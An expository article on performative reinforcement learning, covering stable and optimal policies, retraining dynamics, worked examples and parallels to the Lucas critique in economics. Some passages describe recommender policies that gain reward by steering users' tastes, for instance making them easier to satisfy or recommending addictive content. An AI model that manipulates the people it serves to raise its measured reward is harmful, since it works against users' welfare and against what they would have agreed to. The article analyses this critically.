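# Performative reinforcement learning: stable and optimal policies when deployment changes the environment

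## What changes when a deployed policy alters the environment it is trained on?

Performative reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning theory about systems whose decisions change the conditions they learn from. Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, to collect as much reward as possible over time. It normally assumes that the environment follows the same rules whichever policy is in use. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) dropped that assumption. Its examples are recommender systems, which change who uses a platform and how, and self-driving cars, which change how pedestrians and other drivers behave. The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where it refers to a sentence that carries out an act instead of describing one, such as "I apologize" (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and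 colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*). In machine learning, performativity is the effect of a deployed model or policy on the data or environment later used to judge and train it.

A music service might retrain its recommender every month on the previous month's clicks, likes and listening times. (This schedule is realistic. According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, a vendor's collection of engineering case studies, Netflix pre-trains its recommendation model from scratch monthly and fine-tunes it daily.) In April the engineers train on the logs from March. But the March version of the recommender chose many of the tracks that people heard that month, and so influenced which artists they came to know and like. The April version will likewise affect the April logs, which the engineers will use for training in May.

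*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) simulates such a loop for online shopping, starting from the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers. At each step a simulated customer either picks from the recommender's list, with a fixed probability, or chooses alone. At intervals the recommender retrains on the accumulated purchases. Earlier recommendations also affect the purchases customers make alone, because customers choose partly by popularity, which those recommendations have raised. Over time individual customers bought a wider range of goods, while overall demand concentrated on fewer of them. The simulated customers followed a choice rule that the researchers wrote, so the result illustrates the loop but does not measure its strength on a real platform.

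### The ordinary model

The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process, which has states $s$ (the situations the system can face), actions $a$, probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) models a music recommender this way. The state is the listener's history, the action is the next track, and the next state adds that track and the listener's response to the history. The reward is 1 for a like plus a tenth of the share of the track that the listener played, so one like weighs as much as ten complete listens. The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward ten tracks ahead counts about 35% as much as an immediate one.

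A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to each action in each state. Its value is the expected discounted sum of rewards,

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\, r(s_k,a_k)\right],$$

where the first state comes from a starting distribution $\rho$, the policy supplies the actions and $P$ supplies the later states.

There is another way of writing the same quantity, and much of the theory depends on it. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted amount of time that the policy spends in each pair of state and action:

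$$d(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,\mathbf{1}\{s_k=s,\;a_k=a\}\right].$$

The value is then $\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, the time spent on each state-action pair multiplied by its reward and summed over all pairs. The entries of $d$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 when $\gamma=0.9$. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) and some other papers rescale them to add up to 1. Dividing $d(s,a)$ by the total time in state $s$ recovers the policy.

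An ordinary Markov decision process already allows a policy to have some influence on people. If a music service plays a jazz record, that record becomes part of the listener's history, and the next choice can take account of it. But the rule that connects histories to responses stays fixed. A listener with a given history likes a given track with the same probability in March and in May, whatever the service did to its audience in between. Performativity means that deploying a policy changes this rule.

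### Making the environment depend on the policy

The idea entered machine learning through prediction problems, which involve no sequences of actions. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) introduced a map $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ from a predictive model's parameters $\theta$ to the distribution of data that results from deploying the model. In one of their examples, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A model that fits last year's borrowers well may fit poorly once its own predictions affect the rates that borrowers are charged.

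Mandal and colleagues replaced the data distribution with a Markov decision process. When a learner deploys policy $\pi$, the environment becomes $M(\pi)$, with rewards $r_\pi$ and transition probabilities $P_\pi$. The states, actions, discount factor and starting distribution do not change. The environment map is the rule that determines the rewards and transition probabilities for each policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which this map is constant.

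Neither map specifies a mechanism. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) note in their survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, the formalism for prediction leaves open why the data shift. It is also stateless, so deploying the same model twice gives the same distribution twice, whatever happened in between. Kehrenberg and colleagues add that it assumes people have finished reacting. That may take hours for drivers following a navigation app and years for loan applicants learning how a bank scores them. The basic version of performative reinforcement learning inherits these simplifications. It also lets the environment depend on every detail of the policy, although users seldom see more than its outputs.

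Perdomo and colleagues grant that any case of performative prediction can be treated as a standard reinforcement learning problem in which each deployment is an action, but they argue that this translation discards the structure that makes the problem tractable. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a deployer observes all the data that a model brings about, not just a single score for having deployed it.

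### Why changing transitions are harder

A predictive model can have any parameters $\theta$ from a fixed set, however the data shift. Occupancy measures have less freedom. The time that a policy spends in a state has to come from somewhere, either from starting there or from arriving from other states, and so every occupancy measure in the environment $M(\pi')$ must satisfy

$$\sum_a d(s,a)=\gamma\sum_{s',a'} P_{\pi'}(s \mid s',a')\,d(s',a')+\rho(s)\quad\text{for every state } s.$$

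The transition probabilities appear in this constraint, so the set of achievable occupancy measures changes when deployment changes the transitions, but not when it changes only the rewards.

An invented example shows how far the set of achievable occupancy measures can move. Suppose a listener is either listening or gone for good, and that under last month's policy the listener stays for another track with probability 0.9, whatever the service plays. With $\gamma=0.9$, the constraint on occupancy measures fixes the total discounted listening time at $1/(1-0.9\times0.9)$, about 5.26. The policy can divide that time between familiar and new tracks but cannot change the total. If a new policy tires listeners and the probability of staying drops to 0.8, the total becomes $1/(1-0.9\times0.8)$, about 3.57. Because the totals differ, the two sets of achievable occupancy measures have no members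 in common, and last month's solution is no longer feasible.

A plan can therefore fail to come true. The learner computes an occupancy measure $d$ that is feasible in the current environment, derives a policy from it and deploys that policy. The transitions then change, so the policy's actual occupancy measure may differ from $d$. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Pollatos et al., 2025) makes this point explicitly. In the example, the learner plans for 5.26 units of listening but gets 3.57.

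Researchers accept the moving set because working with policies directly creates other problems. The set of possible policies never changes, but the value is not a concave function of the policy, even in a fixed environment, whereas it is linear in the occupancy measure. Rank and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* that a blend of two stable policies (defined below) need not be stable, which gets in the way of the usual proofs that a stable policy exists. The difference from prediction is also substantive. Mandal finds that choosing at random among several policies cannot in general secure stability when transitions respond abruptly, although the same method works in prediction.

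### One value function with two arguments

The central definitions all come from separating two roles that a policy plays. It chooses the actions, and it brings about the environment in which those actions have their effects. Write

$$V(\pi,\pi')=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\, r_{\pi'}(s_k,a_k)\right]$$

for the value of acting by policy $\pi$ in the environment $M(\pi')$ that policy $\pi'$ produces. The actions come from $\pi$; the rewards and transitions come from $\pi'$.

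The performative value of a policy is $V(\pi,\pi)$, its value in the environment that it produces itself. A policy $\pi_O$ is performatively optimal, or optimal for short, if it has the highest performative value:

$$\pi_O\in\arg\max_{\pi}\,V(\pi,\pi).$$

A policy $\pi_S$ is performatively stable, or stable for short, if no other policy does better in the environment that $\pi_S$ has produced:

$$\pi_S\in\arg\max_{\pi}\,V(\pi,\pi_S).$$

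The values of policies can be arranged in a table with a row for each policy and a column for the environment each policy produces. The performative values lie on the diagonal. An optimal policy has the largest entry on the diagonal, and a stable policy has a diagonal entry that is the largest in its own column. By definition, an optimal policy scores at least as well as any stable one, and the next section covers how large the difference can be. For example, a service with few adverts may build up an audience of patient listeners. A policy with many adverts would earn more if that audience stayed the same, so the policy with few adverts is not stable. It may still be optimal, because heavy advertising would make listeners less patient and so earn less than it first appeared to. Heavy advertising may also be stable, because showing fewer adverts gains little once listeners are impatient and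 about to leave anyway.

The stability test ignores how a rival model would change the environment if it were deployed. Stability can therefore be checked, at least for prediction problems. In the procedure Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, one collects data under the current model, finds the best model for those data, and sees whether it beats the current one. Certifying that a model is optimal would require knowing how every other model performs after its own deployment, and the current data do not contain that information.

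Even checking for stability is harder in reinforcement learning. Data from $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ can be used to score any rival model, but a policy's logs contain rewards only for the actions it took. Mandal and colleagues therefore assume, when data are limited, that the deployed policy makes enough visits to everything the best policy for the new environment would visit. Matveev and colleagues, who have the same problem with their music logs, reweight each logged step by how much more or less likely the new policy is to choose the tracks that the listener heard. This corrects for the old policy's choice of tracks, but not for listeners who respond differently once the new policy is live. In the notation above, it estimates $V(\pi,\pi')$, where $\pi'$ is the policy that produced the logs, but the service will actually obtain $V(\pi,\pi)$.

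Most later research has pursued stable policies. Rank and colleagues let the environment adjust gradually, Pollatos and colleagues allowed for corrupted data, and Mandal and Radanovic (2024) extended the approach to problems with very many states in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*. In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) object that stability is only a stand-in for the optimal policy, which they regard as the real goal. They are right if the score is all that matters. The case for stable policies is that they are easier to find and verify.

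### Retraining as an update rule

The monthly routine of the music service is now easy to write down. Deploy $\pi_t$, observe the environment $M(\pi_t)$, and compute the best policy for it as if it were fixed:

$$\pi_{t+1}\in\arg\max_{\pi}\,V(\pi,\pi_t).$$

This is repeated retraining. A stable policy is a resting point of the rule, since retraining from $\pi_S$ can return $\pi_S$. An optimal policy need not be one, and retraining may carry the service away from it. The parallel with prediction, where the aim is to make a loss $\ell$ small instead of a reward large, looks like this:

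| | Performative prediction | Performative reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| What the learner deploys | parameters $\theta$ | policy $\pi$ |
| What deployment changes | data distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ | rewards $r_\pi$ and transitions $P_\pi$ |
| Score in another's environment | $\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta')}\,\ell(z;\theta)$ | $V(\pi,\pi')$ |
| Retraining | $\theta_{t+1}$ has the lowest average loss on data from $\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)$ | $\pi_{t+1}$ has the highest value in the environment $M(\pi_t)$ |
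| What the learner chooses from | a fixed set of parameters | occupancy measures, whose feasible set moves |

Nothing so far guarantees that the sequence of policies settles down. The known guarantees rely mainly on two conditions, sensitivity and regularisation.

Sensitivity is an upper limit on how much the environment changes per unit of change in the policy. Chen and Huang require the difference between $r_\pi$ and $r_{\pi'}$ to be at most a constant $\epsilon_r$ times the difference between $\pi$ and $\pi'$, and they limit changes in the transitions similarly with a constant $\epsilon_p$. Mandal and colleagues state the same condition in terms of occupancy measures. If both constants are zero, the environment does not react and the theory reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning. If they are small, similar policies produce similar audiences. The condition fails where a slight change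 in policy causes a large change in people's behaviour, for example when one more advert per hour makes a large group of listeners cancel.

Regularisation makes the learner's policy respond less abruptly to small changes in the environment. Suppose there is one state and two tracks, with rewards 0.51 and 0.50, and the policy divides 10 units of discounted time between them. The best policy gives all 10 units to the first track. If next month's data put the second track ahead by the same margin, the best policy gives all 10 to the second. A small change in the environment has reversed the policy, and the new policy may then cause a large change in the environment. Mandal and colleagues subtract a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)^2$ from the value, which favours spreading time out. With $\lambda=0.1$ the two tracks get 5.05 and 4.95 units, and the reversal moves only 0.1 units. A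 larger $\lambda$ makes the policy steadier, but the service then spends more time on inferior tracks, and retraining settles on a policy that is stable for the penalised objective but only approximately stable for the original one. Chen and Huang use a penalty based on entropy instead, which favours randomness in the policy itself.

### What the reward leaves out

All of these definitions use the reward after the environment has reacted to the policy. For a recommender, this reward comes from the clicks, likes and listening times of users whom the policy has already changed. Suppose that months of repetitive playlists make listeners more likely to like familiar songs. The measured reward for familiar songs rises, and the next round of training uses the higher reward without accounting for why it rose. $M(\pi)$ does not represent whether the listeners are better off or would have agreed to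 the change beforehand. A policy that the original audience would have rejected can therefore be optimal, or stable with respect to the audience it has created.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning generally score each step by the user's engagement at that step. Each recommendation's score therefore reflects the user's tastes at that point, including any influence from earlier recommendations. Adding the user's tastes to the state would let the model describe how they change, but Carroll and colleagues argue that it would not settle whether the judgement of the user's earlier or later self should count.

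In performative prediction, a model can also be optimal for its own goal without being good for the people it affects. Izzo and colleagues (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, observe that the distribution an optimal model brings about is "favorable" only in terms of that goal. When the data describe people, the model can induce them to behave in ways that are easy to classify, which may or may not be good for them. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024) shows that accuracy and social welfare can conflict, and that when performativity is strong enough, several outcomes can all be accurate but differ in how well people fare.

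The mathematics allows a reward function that includes a term for users' welfare, but the designer would have to supply that term. If it came from ratings or surveys of the same users, the policy could also change their answers.

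## How far apart can a stable policy and an optimal policy be?

The difference in score between an optimal policy and a stable one depends on how the environment reacts. Two examples are small enough to work out by hand.

### A coin that follows its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on what a forecaster predicts. Each coin has a visible mark, $X=+1$ or $X=-1$. The forecaster chooses a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1 and announces $\tfrac12+\theta X$ as the probability of heads. The true probability is

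$$\Pr(\text{heads}\mid X)=\tfrac12+\mu X+\varepsilon\theta X,$$

where $\mu$ measures how much the mark reveals about the coin and $\varepsilon$ how far the coin follows the forecast. The borrowers in the previous section's bank example behave like such coins. The forecaster's loss is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0.

With $\mu=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$, the best forecast would be $\theta=0.2$ if forecasts didn't affect the coins. Deploying it shifts the odds, so retraining moves the forecast to 0.24, then 0.248, converging to the stable point, $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)=0.25$. Expected loss, including the forecast's effect on the odds, is $\tfrac14-2\mu\theta+(1-2\varepsilon)\theta^2$, which is lowest at the optimal point, $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)\approx0.333$.

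| $\theta$ | Forecast when $X=+1$ | True probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (static solution) | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.1940 |
| 0.25 (stable) | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.1875 |
| 0.333 (optimal) | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1833 |

The optimal forecaster has the lowest loss even though its forecasts are wrong, because misstating the odds makes outcomes more predictable. If $f$ is the forecast and $p$ the true probability of heads, the expected loss is $(f-p)^2+p(1-p)$. The first term is the loss from a wrong forecast. The second is the uncertainty that remains even with a perfect forecast, and it shrinks as the coin becomes more lopsided. The stable forecaster is exactly right, so its loss is only the uncertainty, $0.75\times0.25=0.1875$. The optimal forecaster's error adds 0.0044, but its exaggeration makes the coins more lopsided, which lowers the uncertainty by 0.0086. Someone who needs to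 know the actual odds would still be better off with the stable forecaster, despite its higher loss.

With $\varepsilon=-0.2$, the coins move against the forecast, and the optimal forecaster understates the odds rather than exaggerating them, announcing 0.643 for a coin that lands heads 67.1% of the time.

### A worse action that pays off

Mandal and colleagues give an example with a policy in place of a forecast. There is one state and there are two actions, $a$ and $b$. If the policy plays $a$ with probability $\theta$, the rewards are

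$$r(a)=\tfrac12-\varepsilon\theta,\qquad r(b)=\tfrac12+\varepsilon\theta,$$

with $\varepsilon$ below $\tfrac14$. Action $b$ never pays less than $a$, but playing $a$ more often makes $b$ more rewarding. A music service could be in this position if an occasional unfamiliar track kept listeners from tiring of their favourites.

Always playing $b$ is stable, because both actions then give a reward of $\tfrac12$ and no other policy does better in that environment. It is the only stable policy, because $b$ gives a strictly higher reward whenever $\theta$ is above zero, so retraining drops $a$. The performative value per step is $\tfrac12+\varepsilon\theta(1-2\theta)$, which reaches its maximum of $\tfrac12+\varepsilon/8$ at $\theta=\tfrac14$. For $\varepsilon=0.2$, the optimal policy plays $a$ with probability $\tfrac14$, which lowers the reward for $a$ to 0.45 but raises the reward for $b$ to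 0.55. With a discount factor of 0.9, its total discounted reward is 5.25, against 5 for the stable policy.

### Learning and steering

Both examples follow from an identity that holds for any stable policy $\pi_S$ and any other policy $\pi$. Recall that $V(\pi,\pi')$ is the value of acting by $\pi$ in the environment that $\pi'$ produces. Adding and subtracting $V(\pi,\pi_S)$ gives

$$V(\pi,\pi)-V(\pi_S,\pi_S)=\underbrace{V(\pi,\pi_S)-V(\pi_S,\pi_S)}_{\text{learning}}+\underbrace{V(\pi,\pi)-V(\pi,\pi_S)}_{\text{steering}}.$$

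The learning term is how much the new policy $\pi$ would gain over $\pi_S$ if the environment stayed as it was. It cannot be positive, because $\pi_S is the best policy for that environment. The steering term is how much the change in the environment affects the value of $\pi$. So $\pi$, even when it is optimal, can beat $\pi_S$ only through its effect on the environment, and that effect must outweigh any loss in the learning term.

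In the two-action example, the learning term is zero, so all of the $\varepsilon/8$ comes from steering. In the coin example, moving from 0.25 to 0.333 would raise the loss from 0.1875 to 0.1944 if the coins kept their old odds, but steering shifts the odds and lowers the loss to 0.1833.

The distinction between learning and steering comes from Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Power* (2022), a paper on the market power of digital platforms. They split a model's loss in the same way, with any earlier model as the reference point, and call the split a tautology. For them, learning means fitting the data at hand. Steering means moving people towards behaviour that is easier to predict or more profitable, for example by rewarding video makers for consistency or recommending addictive content to viewers. When the reference point is a stable policy, the learning term also cannot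 be positive.

Steering in this sense need not harm anyone. The service with few adverts in the previous section also gains by steering, because it builds up a patient audience. The same identity applies to a policy that gains by making its users easier to satisfy, and the value function does not distinguish between the two.

Even a very small change of policy can improve on a stable policy. Chen and Huang note that an optimal policy must be a stationary point of the performative value, meaning that no small change of policy improves the value to first order, whereas stability is neither necessary nor sufficient for optimality. A stable policy need not be a stationary point, because a small change affects the value through both the actions and the environment, and stability only rules out gains through the actions. In the two-action example, the value has slope $\varepsilon$ at the stable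 policy, so playing $a$ even occasionally would help. Retraining never leads to this improvement, because playing $a$ has no benefit in the current data.

### When the gap is small

The learning term cannot increase the gap, so the gap is at most the steering term. If deployment changes only the rewards, and each reward differs by at most $\Delta_r$ between the stable policy's environment and the optimal policy's, the gap is at most $\Delta_r/(1-\gamma)$. In the two-action example, this bound is $\varepsilon/4$ per step, twice the true gap.

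Changes in transitions can matter more. Let $\Delta_p$ be the largest total change in the next-state probabilities after any state and action, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. A standard argument then adds up to

$$\frac{\gamma\,\Delta_p}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

to the limit. The square comes from two effects of a long horizon. A changed transition can redirect everything that follows, and the policy faces such a transition at every step. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this limit by 110.

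For prediction, Perdomo and colleagues bound the distance between the models themselves. Their theorem requires the loss to change by at most $L$ per unit of change in the data, and to be strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards at some minimum rate $\kappa$. If the data distribution has sensitivity $\varepsilon$, every stable point and every optimum satisfy

$$\|\theta_{PO}-\theta_{PS}\|\le\frac{2L\varepsilon}{\kappa}.$$

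The proof compares the effects of learning and steering on the loss. Let $D$ be the distance between the two models. Because of the curvature, moving from the stable model to the optimal one raises the loss on the stable model's data by at least $\tfrac{\kappa}{2}D^2$. The resulting shift in the data can lower the loss by at most $L\varepsilon D$. The optimal model's overall loss can't exceed the stable model's, so $\tfrac{\kappa}{2}D^2\le L\varepsilon D$, which gives $D\le 2L\varepsilon/\kappa$. For the coin, $L=2$ and $\kappa=2$, so the limit is 0.4, while the actual distance is 0.083.

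Hardt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that the data change smoothly with the model. They define a firm's performative power $P$ as the largest average change in participants' data that any of its available actions could cause. Their result implies that a stable model's loss exceeds the optimal loss by at most $4LP$, so a firm that can barely influence participants gains little from anticipating its effect on them.

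Mandal and colleagues have a result for reinforcement learning, which concerns the policy that retraining reaches under the penalised objective. Let $S$ be the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $\varepsilon$ the larger of the sensitivities for rewards and transitions. For a suitable penalty weight $\lambda$, that policy's value falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times

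$$\max\left\{\frac{S^{5/3}A^{1/3}\varepsilon^{2/3}}{(1-\gamma)^{14/3}},\;\frac{S\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^{4}}\right\}.$$

The shortfall vanishes as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, but the bound grows steeply with the horizon. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the left-hand expression by about 46,000, while doubling the number of states roughly triples it. With two states, two actions and $\gamma=0.9$, and assuming the unstated constant is 1, the sensitivity must be below about four in ten million for the bound to fall under 10, which is the most any policy could earn with rewards of at most 1. So the theorem describes what happens as performativity becomes very weak, but is of little use for estimating the gap on a real platform. Mandal and colleagues believe a more careful analysis could improve the bound.

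The number of states matters because Mandal and colleagues' proof uses the dual of the learner's optimisation problem, which has a variable for each state, roughly the value of being there. The proof weights changes in transitions by these variables, whose combined size can grow like $S/(1-\gamma)^2$. The penalty also contributes to the error. A larger $\lambda$ brings the stable and optimal solutions of the penalised problem closer together, but it moves both away from the original problem. The simpler limit above contains no $S$ because it assumes that the change in the environment is known and that the learner has already found an exactly stable policy.

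### When the stable policy is the worst one

When the environment reacts more strongly to deployment, stability can be no guide to performance. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) constructed a prediction problem whose only stable model has the highest loss of any model. Every data point $z$ equals $\varepsilon\theta$, and the loss is $-\beta\theta z+\tfrac{\kappa}{2}\theta^2$. Take $\beta=\kappa=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.75$, and let $\theta$ range from −10 to 10. Each round of retraining multiplies $\theta$ by 0.75, so a learner that starts at 10 moves to 7.5, then 5.6, and approaches the stable model at 0.

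But the loss after deployment is $-0.25\,\theta^2$, which starts at −25 and rises towards 0, the worst possible value. Each step nevertheless lowers the loss on the data available at the time. For example, the model with $\theta=7.5$ has a loss of −28.1 on the data from $\theta=10$, but −14.1 after it is deployed. Widening the range of $\theta$ can make the gap arbitrarily large. Miller and colleagues compare stable models to an echo chamber, where people hear their own ideas confirmed without learning whether those ideas are reasonable.

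Perdomo and colleagues' theorem still holds here, but its guarantee that the optimum is within 15 units of the stable point rules out no models, because every allowed model is within 10 units. More generally, the stable point in this example is the worst model whenever $\varepsilon$ exceeds $\kappa/(2\beta)$, and retraining converges to it as long as $\varepsilon$ is below $\kappa/\beta$, so convergence is not evidence that the result is good.

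A stable policy can even be the worst possible one. Suppose a music service plays jazz with probability $\theta$ and pop otherwise, and its listeners come to like whatever they hear most. Jazz gives a reward of $\theta$ and pop gives $(1-\theta)/2$. Playing only jazz is stable and earns 1 per step. Playing only pop is also stable but earns 0.5. Playing jazz one third of the time is stable too, because both genres then give a reward of one third. No policy earns less than this mixture. Retraining is unlikely to end up there, because a small shift toward either genre makes that genre the better choice. But it could easily end up playing only pop and stay there.

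Here, playing only jazz is both stable and optimal, so the distance between a stable policy and the optimum depends on which stable policy the service has reached. The gain requires the policy and the audience to change together, because a jazz audience is worth nothing to a service that still plays only pop. The identity attributes this gain to steering only because it evaluates the new policy on the old audience first.

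### An optimum without a stable point

Sometimes there is no stable point to compare with the optimum. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a forecaster announces a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if $\theta$ is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. Drivers might react this way to a congestion forecast, avoiding a road when the forecast is for a jam and filling it otherwise. When the outcome is 0, the best forecast is 0, but announcing 0 makes the outcome 1. The best forecast is then 1, which makes the outcome 0 again, so retraining alternates between the two forecasts forever. An optimum still exists at $\theta=\tfrac12$, with a squared loss of 0.25.

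Similarly, a stable policy may not exist. Suppose that action $a$ gives a reward of 0 and action $b$ gives a reward of 1 if the policy takes $a$ at least half the time, and that the rewards swap otherwise. The action the policy takes less often then always has the higher reward (at exactly half, $b$ does), so no policy is a best response to the environment it produces. Taking each action half the time is optimal and gives an average reward of $\tfrac12$ per step.

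The problem in both cases is that the reaction jumps suddenly. Mandal and colleagues prove that a stable solution exists whenever the sensitivity of rewards and transitions is finite, however large. Mandal points out that this condition can fail when the environment contains other agents, whose best replies often change abruptly. The condition for an optimum is weaker. Because the set of policies is closed and bounded, an optimum exists whenever the performative value varies continuously with the policy.

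### Who moves first

Game theory has a name for each of the two targets. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to an action and a follower then replies. Kehrenberg and colleagues introduce it with firms that choose how much to produce. Suppose that two firms have no costs and that the price is 12 minus their total output. If each firm produces the best reply to the other's output, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one firm commits first, its best choice is 6 units. The other firm's best reply is then 3 units, so the price is 3 and the leader earns 18.

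The leader's gain has the same two parts as before. If the leader made 6 units while the rival still made 4, the leader's profit would fall from 16 to 12. When the rival cuts its output to 3 units, the leader's profit rises to 18.

In performative reinforcement learning, the learner leads by deploying a policy, and the environment map determines how the environment responds. An optimal policy is the leader's best commitment, given how everyone will respond. Perdomo and colleagues show that this holds exactly in strategic classification, where a bank publishes a rule for granting loans and applicants adjust their features in response. A stable policy corresponds to a Nash equilibrium, in which the applicants have adapted to the rule and the bank has no better rule for the applicants as they now are. This reading assumes that people respond by pursuing their own aims, but Mandal and colleagues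 stress that the environment map does not require that.

The leader's optimum is not in general a Nash equilibrium, although Kehrenberg and colleagues describe it as one too. Only the follower is giving a best reply. Once the follower has settled on 3 units, the leader would do better to make 4.5 and earn 20.25.

Competition can push firms from the optimal point towards the stable one. In a model by Hardt and colleagues, participants spread evenly over $C$ identical firms, and each firm allows for its own effect on the population. In the coin example, each firm's forecast would cause $1/C$ of the reaction, and the equilibrium would be $\theta=\mu/(1-\varepsilon(1+1/C))$. One firm chooses 0.333, two firms choose 0.286 and ten choose 0.256, approaching the stable 0.25 as more firms enter. Every firm would profit from more lopsided coins, but when there are many firms, each one's exaggeration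 hardly affects the coins. If the firms colluded, they would all choose 0.333, as a single firm does.

To keep an optimal policy that is not stable, the learner also has to commit to it even though its own data appear to favor another. In the two-action example, $b$ has a higher reward than $a$ in the data logged under the optimal policy, so routine retraining would drop $a$ and lose the benefit. Economists had already encountered this problem of commitment in government policy.

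## Which earlier ideas in economics and social science anticipated this?

In the 1970s, governments planned taxes and spending with statistical models that economists fitted to past data and refitted as new data arrived. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that such models could not predict the effects of a new policy, even if they forecast the next few quarters well. Their equations describe how households and firms behave, which depends partly on the policy they expect, so a change in policy also changes the equations.

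### The Lucas critique

Lucas proposed to write the economy as

$$y_{t+1}=F(y_t,\,x_t,\,\theta(\lambda),\,\varepsilon_t),$$

where $y_t$ is the state of the economy, $x_t$ the government's action and $\varepsilon_t$ a random shock. The parameters $\lambda$ describe the rule by which the government chooses its actions, and $\theta$ describes how people behave. Standard practice treated $\theta$ as fixed. Making it depend on $\lambda$ gives an environment map, because the policy now determines how the economy moves from one state to the next. An economist who tests a new rule in a model fitted under the old one calculates $V(\pi,\pi')$, but the government will get $V(\pi,\pi)$.

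The best-known case is the Phillips curve, the historical tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. The large models of the time implied that a government could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted permanently higher inflation. In Lucas's example, which uses output instead of unemployment, producers see the price of their own product before they know the general price level. When their price rises, they cannot tell whether demand for their product has grown, which would be a reason to produce more, or whether all prices have gone up. They make the best guess that past experience allows, and total output then differs from its trend by

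$$w\,b\,(\text{inflation}-\pi^e),\qquad w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

Here $\pi^e$ is the inflation that producers expect, and $b$ measures how strongly they respond to a rise in their relative price. The variance $\tau^2$ measures how much prices differ between markets, and $\sigma^2$ measures how unpredictable the general price level is.

Suppose that $b=1$, the two variances are equal and inflation averages 2%. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above trend, and a statistician will see the same relation year after year. A government might then choose 6% inflation permanently, hoping for 2% more output. Output rises at first but returns to trend once producers come to expect 6%. If the new policy also makes prices more erratic, tripling $\sigma^2$, then $w$ falls from a half to a quarter, and even surprise inflation has half its former effect.

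Forecasters could miss this problem because they kept adjusting their models. Lucas observed that they rarely used data from before 1947, and that after a run of errors in one direction they shifted an equation's constant to compensate. Both practices are sensible for forecasting the next quarter, but the resulting accuracy doesn't show that the model can evaluate a new policy. Similarly, a music service that retrains its model every month may predict next month's likes well and still misjudge the effects of a very different recommender.

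Lucas credited Frank Knight, John Muth and Milton Friedman, and wrote that the founders of econometrics had anticipated most of his criticisms. Ragnar Frisch (1938) and Trygve Haavelmo (1944) had already made versions of the argument. Haavelmo illustrated it with the relation between a car's throttle and its top speed. A driver can measure this relation precisely on a flat road, but it may no longer hold once any part of the car changes.

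The size of the problem depends on how strongly behaviour responds to policy. Lucas made a rough calculation for a tax credit on business equipment. Forecasters usually assumed that firms would regard any credit as permanent, but a government fighting a recession offers it temporarily so that firms bring purchases forward. He calculated an effect about 4.5 times the standard forecast for a credit that stays off for five years on average and then lasts for one, and about seven times for a credit that constantly comes and goes. These figures come from a model rather than observed investment, and he expected more realistic investment delays to lower them somewhat.

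Evidence from actual economies is mixed. In a 1973 comparison of 18 countries, Lucas found that surges in demand had almost no effect on output in Argentina and Paraguay, where demand was by far the most erratic. His theory predicts this, but the result depends heavily on those two countries. Keynesian economists who looked for shifts in behaviour after policy changes generally concluded that the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s had other main causes. Such negative findings call for caution, because Jesper Lindé's *Testing for the Lucas Critique* (2001) simulates an economy in which the critique matters and finds that a standard statistical test often fails to detect it in samples of realistic length.

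### Rules and discretion

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, simulated a government that sets a tax credit for investment and responds to changes in firms' behavior only by refitting its model. Economists estimate how firms invest, and the government computes the best rule for the credit, assuming firms will keep investing the same way. Firms then adapt to the new rule, the economists conclude that the economy has changed, and they estimate again. This is repeated retraining, which Kydland and Prescott believed was essentially what governments were doing.

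The process usually converged. Whenever it did, they searched for a better rule and found one, typically a substantially better one. In one run, the first two rounds improved the economy's performance, but performance then deteriorated, and the final rule was worse than never varying the credit. In another run, each new rule caused a larger change in investment than the last, so the economy fluctuated more and more.

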